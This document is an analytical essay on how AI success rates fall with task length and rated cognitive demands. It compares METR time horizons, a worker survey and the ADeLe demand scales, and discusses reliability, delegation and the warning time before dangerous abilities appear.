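Mertens and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation by the slope of the success curve. In a "crashing wave", the curve is steep, so as it shifts towards longer tasks, AI systems go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on tasks near the edge of their ability. In a "rising tide", the curve is nearly flat, and success improves on short and long tasks together. Mertens said in MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* that a crashing wave suddenly knocks over a few people on a beach, while a rising tide slowly surrounds everyone. The researchers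 conclude that their results support a rising tide, which they note could still be disruptive if it came quickly.

This conclusion depends on human time measuring the difficulty of the survey's tasks well. If it doesn't, success could change abruptly on individual tasks while the average for each task length rose gradually. For example, newer models might suddenly succeed at contract summaries but not staff rosters. If both take people about three hours, the average for three-hour tasks would rise modestly.

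The flat slope also makes the study's time horizons hard to interpret. In the first version, the task length at which leading models had a 50% success rate doubled every 3.8 months, compared with about seven months in METR's long-run trend. But success at any given length improved by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues point out that a small upward shift in a nearly flat curve moves its 50% point a long way, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

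The quality standard has a similarly large effect. In the second quarter of 2024, leading models had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally sufficient answers and nine minutes for answers of average quality. With a slope of about 0.09, as in that version, a ten-percentage-point drop in the success rate is enough to cut the horizon to a twentieth.

### Whether slopes differ between occupations and models

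Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each of 22 occupation groups. The table shows some of the results from the first version, converted to slopes per doubling, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Occupations | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per doubling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 69% | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
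| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 53% | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Arts, design, media and sports | 1,035 | 55% | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Computing and mathematics | 1,955 | 56% | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63% | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Legal | 250 | 47% | 0.01 | −0.18 to 0.20 |

Only personal care exceeds METR's cut-off of 0.25. The standard errors reported by Mertens and colleagues don't support their description of the slopes as sharply different. A common test takes each estimate's distance from the overall average in standard errors, squares it, and adds up the results. If all 22 groups had the same true slope, chance would produce a total of about 21, and the published figures give between 22 and 23. Even the slope for personal care isn't very surprising, since the chance that at least one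 of 22 groups would be that far from the average is nearly one in five. The table is therefore weak evidence that steepness varies between occupations, and most of the groups with slopes near zero have few ratings.

The result for computing and mathematics is more informative because this work is the closest to METR's tasks. Its slope is no steeper than the average for all occupations, and even the top of its confidence interval is far below 0.6. The gap between the two studies therefore can't be mainly due to the difference between software and office work. More likely causes are the form of the tasks, how people graded them and the source of the human times.

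The study is also one of the few to test directly whether AI systems differ in steepness. In the larger dataset, the slope was 0.10 per doubling for models with more than 100 billion parameters and 0.07 for smaller ones. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, which is almost four times its standard error. But its practical effect is small. When a typical task becomes ten times longer, the larger models lose about eight percentage points and the smaller ones about six. Models released since the start of 2025 have almost exactly the same slope as older ones.

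### Why the curve is so much flatter than METR's

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original results with their own formula and found a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. This is lower than METR's usual 0.6 per doubling, probably because the refit combined AI systems with very different time horizons in one curve. The refitted slope is still four times the slope in the worker survey.

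METR's very short tasks do not explain the gap, since leaving them out lowered METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Averaging over different models doesn't seem to explain it either, because the survey's curves for individual models were not systematically steeper than its combined curve. Averaging over occupations is also not the main cause. If it had flattened the curve, comparing tasks within the same occupation should have given a steeper slope, but the slope fell from 0.08 to 0.05 per doubling.

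Errors in the reported times are a more serious possibility. To test this, Mertens and colleagues started with METR's slope of 1.08 and simulated random errors in their own task times. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error was a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly large.

That threshold is too high because the simulation treats the reported times as correct and adds errors to them, when the reported times already include participants' errors. The reported times have a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings. If errors account for three-quarters of the variance, a true slope of 1.08 would appear as about 0.27. A median error of only a factor of about 2.4 would be enough to cause this. Judging by Barry's measurements, experts' estimates for METR's tasks are off by a median factor of about 2, and there is little reason to expect survey participants to do better. Errors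 of that size would by themselves lower the slope from 1.08 to about 0.56.

If errors explained the whole gap, the tasks would be much more alike in length than the reported times suggest, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 2.2 of the typical length. This is plausible, since every scenario is about 150 words long and every answer is limited to 700. A participant who reports a week for a task may be counting the meetings, research and waiting it normally involves. The scenario already supplies the information from that work, so the language model has much less to do.

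Grading could also flatten the curve. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the first version of the study, suggests that participants may have become tired or graded answers to long tasks too generously. The post offers no data for this and describes itself as a layperson's assessment written with help from AI. The study provides some evidence against the simplest versions of this objection. Grades from participants who passed all the attention checks produced the same slope as grades from those who failed one. In the first version, counting only answers of average quality or better also left the slope almost unchanged.

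But a stricter threshold doesn't help if participants can't tell good answers to long tasks from bad ones. A person can check that a short customer email makes sense, but may not be able to tell whether a 700-word outline for a training program would work. Ratings that depend partly on style or luck would make success look similar at every length. METR's tasks largely avoid this problem because a program checks whether the answer works.

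### Success in everyday use

Data on how people use Claude also give a fairly flat curve. Anthropic found that Claude's success rate is lower on tasks that take people longer, and compared this with METR's results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the analysis covered a million Claude.ai conversations and a million transcripts from Anthropic's API, all from November 2025. On the API, the success rate was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% for those that would take more than five hours.

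If typical tasks in these two groups take 20 minutes and ten hours, the slope is about 0.12 per doubling. This is closer to the slope in the worker survey than to the slope in METR's suite, even though the tasks are real requests rather than written scenarios. But Claude estimated both the human time and whether each attempt succeeded from the transcripts, so errors in either could make the measured slope too shallow.

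People also choose which tasks to give Claude. Someone who expects it to fail at a ten-hour task may not ask, or may give it only the easier parts. The long tasks in the data are then unusually suitable for AI, so success falls less than it would on a random sample of long tasks, and the curve can look gradual even if the model's performance drops steeply with difficulty.

### Three explanations of a flat slope

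The simplest explanation of a flat curve is that the AI system's chance of success on individual tasks really does fall slowly as they get longer and harder.

Another explanation is that human time is a poor measure of difficulty for this kind of work. A person needs twice as long to convert a data file with twice as many fields, but the extra fields need not be harder than the others. Short tasks can also be hard, such as spotting a subtle contradiction in a contract. The system may reliably complete some tasks of every length and reliably fail others, so its average performance hardly changes with length.

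If a spread in task difficulty alone explained the worker survey's slope of 0.08, human time would have to be almost useless as a guide to difficulty. Even if success on every task were a perfect step, the averaging formula implies a spread of about 20 doublings, or a factor of nearly a million, compared with the factor of 4.7 that Moss estimated for METR's suite. The larger figure is best read as a sign that human time is the wrong scale, not as a literal estimate of how much the tasks differ.

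The tasks may also cover too narrow a range of human times. This makes the fitted slope much less precise and more vulnerable to errors in those times, though it doesn't in itself make the slope too low. Suppose the true slope is 0.6 and all the times are experts' estimates with errors as large as METR's. The fitted slope will still be about 0.5 if tasks are spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, but only about 0.2, below METR's cut-off, if they all take between one and 16 hours. A narrow range can also fall within a stretch where difficulty barely changes, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

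These explanations probably matter more in some domains than in others. For Video-MME, the obvious explanation is human time. For the worker survey, the most likely explanation is poor time estimates combined with tasks that differ less than their reported lengths suggest. The study didn't test the same model repeatedly on the same scenario, so there is little evidence that the models themselves get worse as gradually as the curve suggests.

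Repeating runs and adding much shorter and much longer tasks would help to distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true and the system succeeds about half the time on the original tasks.

| Explanation | Repeated runs of the same task | Slope after adding much shorter and longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance declines gradually | often mixed | stays shallow |
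| Human time measures difficulty poorly | mostly agree | stays shallow |
| The range of tasks is too narrow | often mixed | becomes steeper |

In work without automatic scoring, several people would have to rate each answer. Otherwise, a mix of successes and failures could come from disagreement between raters instead of differences between the answers. In the worker survey, one participant rated all five answers to a scenario, so if all five got low marks, we can't tell whether the task was hard or the participant was strict. If the same people rated overlapping sets of scenarios, a statistical model could estimate both task difficulty and rater strictness.

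With enough overlapping results, researchers could also estimate each task's difficulty from AI performance and plot it against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's suite. They suggest that difficulty should rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the logarithm of human time, which means that human time explains at least half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite does well by this standard overall, despite the flat stretch in the middle. If the plot for office work showed large differences in difficulty but no upward trend, researchers would need a better predictor than time.

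A simpler improvement would be to measure human times more accurately. Researchers could pay several experienced workers to complete each of a few hundred office tasks and record how long they took, instead of asking one person for an estimate. They could also write short and long versions of the same task, such as summarizing two customer complaints or 200, so that length changed while the type of work stayed the same. Or they could rate how much knowledge, reasoning and attention each task demands. If success fell steeply as those ratings rose but stayed flat against human time, the flat curve would be a result of using time to measure difficulty.

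## Success curves on rated scales of task demands

The time a task takes humans combines every kind of difficulty into one number, but a task can be hard because it requires specialist knowledge or a long chain of logic. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated tasks separately on 18 such demands and plotted a success curve for each AI system on each demand.

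### Rating what a question demands

Eleven of the 18 scales describe cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Five describe knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which is the time a human would need, on a logarithmic scale. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

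Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. A question can have very different levels on different scales. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

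To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for each extra level to cut the share of people who can answer by a factor of ten. They used this as a rule of thumb and didn't test it on a representative sample. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a blog post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a follow-up project is trying to anchor the levels in results from the world population, but the extrapolation is still too fragile to rely on. If the levels are closer together on one scale than on another, performance will seem to fall more gradually on the first scale for that reason alone.

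GPT-4o rated each question on every scale. For each scale, it received a description of every level with three example questions and reasoned step by step before choosing a level. The collection, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, so GPT-4o produced almost 290,000 ratings.

Five of the researchers checked the method on 900 questions, 50 for each scale. Three researchers rated each question, and they discussed any they had placed two or more levels apart. Their index of agreement is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they differ as much as random ratings would. It averaged 0.83 among the researchers and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o.

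The rating errors can be larger than those figures suggest. By the standard formula for this index, two raters who always differ by exactly one level on a six-level scale score 0.83, and a score of 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels. If GPT-4o's errors are that large, a true slope of 2 per level would appear as about 1.3 under the averaging formula from the first section.

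The choice of GPT-4o as the rater seems to matter little. In the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3. Its ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's, at 0.83, and predicted AI systems' success about equally well.

### From ratings to a success curve

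Very few questions make only one demand. For each level on a scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore plot the success rate using only questions rated at that level on the scale and no higher on any other. For example, one question in the collection is rated 2 for identifying relevant information but 3 for attention, so it doesn't count towards the curve for identifying relevant information.

They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates at the different levels. To make sure the curve falls, they add an artificial data point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. A system's "ability" on the scale is the area under the curve, which is normally almost the same as the level at which the curve crosses 50% success.

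The worked example is the curve of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct for knowledge of the natural sciences, which draws on 3,785 questions and gives an ability of 4.3. The model's average accuracy on these questions is 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions could lower that average to below 40% without changing the curve, which depends only on the success rate at each level.

Zhou and colleagues don't report the slope. But if success is 50% at level 4.3 and below 40% at level 5, the log-odds fall by at least 0.41 over 0.7 levels, so the slope is at least 0.6 per level. The table shows what different slopes would mean for a model with this ability.

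| Slope per level | Success at level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | 90%-to-10% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 69% | 54% | 40% | 7.3 levels |
| 1 | 91% | 79% | 57% | 33% | 4.4 levels |
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 65% | 20% | 2.2 levels |

A model with an ability of 4.3 could get high-school science questions (level 3) right about two-thirds of the time or more than nine times out of ten, depending on the slope. With the lowest slope, the fall from 90% to 10% success is wider than the whole scale, so neither end of it would appear in the data.

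### Questions that make several demands

Selecting questions by their dominant demand doesn't remove the influence of the other demands. Suppose a system can meet any single level-4 demand 80% of the time, and its success on each demand is independent of the others. It would answer 80% of questions with one level-4 demand, but only 33% of questions with five. Both kinds of question count equally towards the curve's level-4 point.

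This can make curves too steep. The other demands can't exceed 1 at level 1, but they can reach 4 at level 4. Success then falls along the curve partly because the other demands rise too. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their curves depend on how demands happen to be correlated in the collection.

Uneven abilities cause a different problem. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a system with an ability of 6 in the formal sciences and 1 in the natural sciences. If a question demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, the system will probably fail because its natural science is too weak. But the failure counts against its formal science and is left out of its natural-science curve. Such failures make the formal-science curve lower and often flatter than it should be.

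The post also points out that one ability can substitute for another. For example, a question may ask for the distance between two villages and supply documents from which to calculate it. A system that already knows the distance can answer without the geometry or attention to detail that the question is rated as requiring.

Predictions that use all the ratings together give some idea of how demands combine. Zhou and colleagues compared a logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The regression adds up the effects of the demands, so a low demand on one scale always offsets a high one on another. The random forest can also capture cases where a single excessive demand is enough to cause failure. On familiar benchmarks, it predicted success better than the regression for all 15 language models they tested.

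They also tried a simple formula that needs only a system's abilities. It assumes a slope of 1 on every scale, calculates the chance of meeting each demand and takes a kind of average. Its predictions were clearly worse than the random forest's. This could be partly because the formula ignores differences in slope, but the random forest also learns many other patterns. Using each scale's fitted slope in the formula would test directly how much the slopes improve the predictions.

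### Which curves are steep

The 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study ranged from Babbage-002, which answered 10% of the questions correctly, to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. The researchers describe the curves for attention and for "calibrating knowns and unknowns" (recognizing what one does and doesn't know) as steep and similar across models. The curves for social-science knowledge were flatter and differed more between models.

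Carroll expected a similar pattern in people, with steep curves for sensory abilities and gradual ones for bodies of knowledge. A model may know a great deal about one historical period and little about another, even if questions about both require an undergraduate degree. Less reliable ratings may also contribute, because they flatten the curve. The human raters agreed least about social-science knowledge, with an index of 0.70 compared with 0.91 for attention. The researchers also judged steepness from graphs, without publishing slopes or testing the differences.

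In the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues added a rough numerical check. They correlated each demand's level with success on questions where that demand dominated. The correlation was negative for 17 of the 18 scales, as expected if higher levels are harder. Spatial reasoning was the exception, and the correlations were also weak for social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge and understanding other minds. The collection has few questions that make high demands of these kinds, so the weak correlations may be poor evidence of how AI systems fail.

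Reasoning models differed from the others mainly in the position of certain curves. On identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, they still had some success at the highest levels, while most other models reached their limit around level 4. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions. Reasoning models were also better at logic and quantities, but performance on knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Training a model to reason therefore seems to shift some of its curves but not others, and it is unknown whether it also makes them steeper.

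The *Nature* version reports a steep fall on OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of the problems in the easy half and 13.3% in the hard half, a drop of about 2.4 in log-odds. The reasoning ratings are mostly 3 or 4 in the easy half and mostly 4 in the hard half, so the average rises by less than one level. If the increase in reasoning demand alone caused the drop, the slope would be steeper than 2.4 log-odds per level.

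The true slope for reasoning is probably lower, because the hard problems are also somewhat longer and less familiar. Zhou and colleagues say the drop occurs because the model's ability is close to the demand levels where the two halves differ. They say that much weaker or stronger models can lose less than ten percentage points between the same two halves. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums up the wider argument by saying that AI can reason, "but only to a point". Studies that reached opposite conclusions about AI reasoning often used benchmarks with very different levels of demand.

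### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict success on questions that a system hasn't attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model on the 19 numbers and tested it on held-out questions from familiar tasks, on new tasks, and on new benchmarks. One alternative method used the average of numerical representations of a question's words. Another used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's full text.

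The *Nature* version adds a much simpler method for comparison, in which GPT-4o rates each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. The table shows the probability that each method predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen question the model got right than for a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The figures are averages weighted toward stronger models.

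| Test questions | 19 ratings | Word averages | Fine-tuned Llama | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked questions as well as the 19 ratings did, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with a few seconds on a laptop for the predictor based on the ratings. On new benchmarks, the ratings had the advantage, and the word averages did no better than guessing. Probabilities predicted from the ratings were also more accurate, differing from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 4 and 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

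On new benchmarks, the single difficulty rating predicted success slightly better than the fine-tuned Llama and gave about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing that the 19 ratings gave. Most of the ratings' predictive power on unfamiliar material therefore comes from general difficulty. The separate scales add some, but the evidence that AI systems have 18 distinct success curves is weaker than the evidence that they succeed less often on harder questions.

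Some of the predictive power also comes from how benchmarks are designed. The random forest scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks when it used only atypicality, volume and unguessability.

Predictions were worse for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, predictions based on the 19 ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. If a curve's steepest part lies beyond the hardest questions, the data contain few failures for a predictor to learn from.

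### Systems beyond the top of the scale

This shortage has become more serious as AI systems have improved. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* examines 21 language models and reports that the best abilities now exceed 5 on every group of scales. But the collection has no questions above level 5, so these 50% points are extrapolated from questions that the systems usually get right.

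The slope then has a large effect on the estimated ability. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of level-3 questions and 80% of level-5 questions. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 0.78 and reaches 50% at level 6.8. If a second system succeeds on only 90% of level-3 questions and the same 80% at level 5, its slope is 0.41 and its curve reaches 50% at level 8.4. The second system has a worse record but a higher estimated ability. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem, since failures on short tasks lengthened its 50% horizon. The artificial point at level 20 hardly helps, because both curves are close to zero there.

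Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the existing levels and applying a second set of descriptions, from 5 to 10+, to the questions now at the top. This would also require new, harder questions. The blog post recommends measuring reliability as well as ability, which would mean reporting something like the slope.

The post also notes that several important model families, including Claude, are missing, and that the systems answered text questions without tools. The scales therefore don't yet cover AI agents that run code or work on a task for hours. Such work may require new scales, such as one for recovering from mistakes, and rating the task as a whole may not be enough if its demands change along the way.

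### Failures on easy questions

An earlier study by the same research group, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), examined the easy end of the curve. It found that language models still made errors on questions that people find easy, and that there was no range of difficulty in which the models never failed. These errors kept the top of the success curve below 100%, so even a steep fall at higher difficulty would not have made the models reliable on easy questions. The study also found that people became worse at predicting the models' performance as the models became more capable.

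The ADeLe collection isn't well suited to testing whether this has changed. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models about as capable as GPT-4 scored below 75%, so very easy questions are scarce. Their logistic curve also can't level off below 100%, so occasional failures on easy questions would flatten it.

Their predictions suggest that the range of fairly reliable performance has grown. In the *Nature* version, the random forest gave GPT-3.5-Turbo at least a 90% chance of success on only 92 of the 16,108 questions, compared with 5,615 for GPT-4o and 8,926 for o1. These probabilities were close to the actual success rates, but even if o1 succeeded on 95% of its 8,926 questions, it would still get about 450 wrong.

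More recent systems may not have eliminated such errors either, judging by Claude Opus 4.6's failures on some of METR's short tasks.

Showing that a system almost never fails easy questions would require a much larger test and nearly perfect grading. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator would need the system to answer about 3,000 easy questions without an error. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of their automatic grades by hand and found that 98 were right. That is accurate enough for fitting a curve, but grading errors at a rate of about one in 50 could hide real failures or create false ones.

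## What steepness implies for delegating work and for warning time

People who can't easily check an AI system's work need to know which tasks it almost always completes. Ord considers 99% reliability necessary for much useful work. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and estimates of them depend heavily on the formula used for the curve, as the comparison of hazard rates showed.

### High-reliability horizons

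The table extends that comparison to more success rates, again for a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. It adds a logistic curve with the 99.5% ceiling that Barry tried in the research note for METR.

| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 1 h 49 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 57 min | 3.6 min | 15 s |
| Logistic, slope 0.6, capped at 99.5% | 54 min | 1.6 min | none |
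| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 31 min | 37 s | under 1 s |

The longest horizon is 3.5 times the shortest at 90% success and 17 times the shortest at 99%. The capped curve never reaches 99.9%, but among the other curves, the longest horizon at that level is almost 80 times the shortest.

Enough data could show which curve is right. On 3.6-minute tasks, the predicted failure rates are 0.3% for the constant hazard rate, 1% for the logistic curve, 1.5% for the capped logistic curve and 2.8% for the Weibull curve. An evaluator would need about 100 different tasks of that length to tell the constant hazard rate from the Weibull curve, and about 2,000 to tell the logistic curve from the capped one. METR's whole suite had only 228 tasks. Running the same tasks more often would help little, because repeated runs of one task usually give the same result.

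Small errors in the slope also matter more at high success rates. If the slope is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the logistic 80% horizon rises from 1 hour 45 minutes to about 3 hours, but the 99% horizon rises sixfold, from 1.2 to 7.6 minutes. In an October 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Pranay Mahendrakar argues more generally that every forecast of high reliability depends on which account of failure is right, while the trend in 50% horizons hardly does.

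Delegating work can be worthwhile at well below 99% reliability if the work is quick to check. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work and always reveals a failure. If running the system costs almost nothing, delegating saves time whenever the chance of success is above 10%. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, that includes tasks of up to about 150 hours if the slope is 0.6, but only up to 26 hours if the slope is 2. If nobody can check the work and it has to be 99% reliable, the limits are 3.6 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and almost two and a half hours with a slope of 2. For the same horizon, a steeper curve therefore lets people delegate longer tasks when they can't check the work, but only shorter ones when checking is quick. Ord similarly observes that, among systems with the same 50% horizon, those with a more gradual decline succeed more often on very long tasks and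 less often on short ones.

### The reliability gap

Repeated runs measure reliability with less extrapolation. Merlet Echavarría calculates in *The reliability gap* (October 2026), which Zhao cites, that the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. For a system with a 12-hour horizon, that length would be about five hours.

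If every task of a given length were equally hard for the system, four successes in a row would be much rarer than they are. To have a 50% chance of four successes, the system would need an 84% chance on each attempt. With a slope of 0.6, it would reach that only on tasks 6.8 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the system instead always completed some tasks and always failed the others, one success would guarantee four, so there would be no gap. Measured in doublings of task length, the actual gap is a little less than halfway between these extremes.

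This affects what a delegator should do about failures. On five-hour tasks, the system in this example has a 68% chance of success on a single attempt. The middle column of the next table applies if the chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), chosen to give 68% success on one attempt and 50% on four in a row.

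| Chance of success on five-hour tasks | All tasks equally hard | Estimate from the reliability gap | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| At least one success in four attempts | 99% | 84% | 68% |
| Next attempt, after one success on the same task | 68% | 86% | 100% |
| Next attempt, after four successes | 68% | 95% | 100% |
| Next attempt, after one failure | 68% | 29% | 0% |

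Retries help most when failures are random slips. The closer a system is to all-or-nothing, the more likely a second attempt is to fail for the same reason as the first. Retrying also requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

By contrast, testing a task beforehand is useful because the result of one attempt is good evidence about the next. It suits recurring work, such as a weekly sales report, where the system can first redo an earlier report. For a one-off job, a successful test already completes the work. A few successful tests also don't establish high reliability. Under the assumptions in the middle column, the system would need about 23 successes in a row before its chance of success on the next attempt reached 99%.

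Some systems are less consistent than this. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but succeeded eight times out of eight on only 25% of tasks. That is still far more than the 2% expected if all tasks had been equally hard.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares the reliability of AI agents with their accuracy on a customer-service benchmark and on GAIA. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools. *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, reports that over 18 months accuracy improved substantially but reliability only modestly, with similar results for all three major AI providers. People who delegate a recurring task rarely word the request exactly the same way each time, so a success in testing may predict later success less well than METR's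 repeated runs suggest.

### Predicting success on a particular task

Predicting a task's difficulty from its description takes fewer resources than testing every task in advance. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for coding agents, using published results from four benchmarks that cover software issues, terminal work and making programs faster.

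The method first fits a Rasch model to the results to estimate each task's difficulty and each agent's ability. It then describes each task in numbers. Some come from a language model's internal representation of the task's text, and others are a language model's ratings of 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. A linear regression learns to predict difficulty from these numbers. For a new task, the method calculates the chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's predicted difficulty.

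The researchers also treat each agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. The method can therefore predict how an untested combination will perform, provided its data cover the model and the scaffold separately. A full run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 per agent on average, so predictions could save money.

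Ge and colleagues measured accuracy by how well their predictions ranked successes above failures, the same measure Zhou and colleagues used for their demand ratings. On tasks left out of the fit, Ge and colleagues' predictions were significantly more accurate on all four benchmarks than a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate for every task. Combining the two kinds of description improved the predictions only slightly over using one.

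Three features of the method limit its use for delegation. The descriptions draw on the issue, the code, the reference solution and its tests, but someone deciding whether to delegate a bug fix doesn't have the solution yet. The accuracy measure only checks whether the predictions are in the right order, so it can't show whether agents succeed 95% of the time when the prediction is 95%. The Rasch model also gives every agent the same slope, so on easy tasks its predictions will be too low for an agent whose performance falls unusually steeply and too high for one whose performance falls gradually.

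AI agents could instead predict their own success. Princeton University's summary of the reliability study reports that agents' stated confidence has come noticeably closer to their actual accuracy, but that their ability to tell the tasks they will solve from those they won't has stagnated. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and claims 70% confidence on every one has the right average confidence, but that confidence doesn't help anyone choose which tasks to give it.

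Good task-level predictions would be very valuable because they would let a delegator use the steeper curve for individual tasks. Suppose a delegator knew that a system's 50% point for one kind of work was 12 hours. With an individual slope of about 1.4, the estimate from METR's repeated runs, the logistic 99% horizon would be about 75 minutes instead of 3.6 minutes. This is still an extrapolation, but it makes many useful tasks look reasonable to delegate.

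People who delegate work to AI also need a curve measured on their own tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected onto METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published on internal use of their systems. The projections were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, a difference of about five doublings. The comparison is rough, because researchers' daily work is less tidy than a benchmark and companies may count success differently. But an error of five doublings in the curve's position would matter more to most people delegating work than any plausible error in its slope.

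### From slope to warning time

The slope also affects how long people have between the first signs of a dangerous ability and its reliable use. For a fixed task, doubling the horizon has the same effect as halving the task's length. The rise from 10% to 90% success therefore takes as many doublings as the success curve is wide, which is 4.39 / s:

time from 10% to 90% success = (4.39 / s) × doubling time of the horizon

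The table uses the recent doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports and METR's long-run figure of about seven months.

| Slope per doubling | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 26 months | 51 months |
| 1.4 | 3.1 | 11 months | 22 months |
| 2 | 2.2 | 8 months | 15 months |

The doubling time is more certain than the slope, and it hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The length of the horizon is less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. At the recent rate of growth, this would move the date on which a system reaches 50% success on a given task by more than four months, but it wouldn't change how long the success rate takes to rise.

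The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian could test this assumption only up to 30 hours, and many dangerous projects would take people weeks or months.

Even a correct formula needs a forecast of how fast the horizon will grow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November, news reports put the horizon at about a working week.

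Progress also comes in steps, because companies release new models every few months. METR's estimates rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. On a task that Opus 4.5 completed 10% of the time, a single release with an increase of that size would raise the success rate to 19% if the slope were 0.6, and to 58% if it were 2.

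Evaluators can gain warning time by looking for rarer successes. If a system has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task, it will fail all of METR's usual eight attempts 43% of the time. About 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a system that succeeds 1% of the time. At 3.6 months per doubling, noticing the ability at 1% instead of 10% provides an extra 14 months if the slope is 0.6, but only four if it is 2. These months matter because a 10% success rate may already be dangerous. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts, and can tell which one worked, would succeed 65% of the time.

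### One dangerous ability or a whole class of work

The right slope depends on what people want to be warned about. METR's average slope of about 0.6 applies to a broad class of tasks, because improving systems master the easy ones long before the hard ones. The steeper slope of roughly 1.1 to 1.5 applies to any single task.

A company that wants to know when AI will take over most week-long programming jobs should use the average slope, but a government worried about one specific ability, such as breaking into a particular kind of control system, should use the steeper one. At the recent rate of growth, the success rate takes more than two years to rise from 10% to 90% for the programming jobs and about a year for the single ability.

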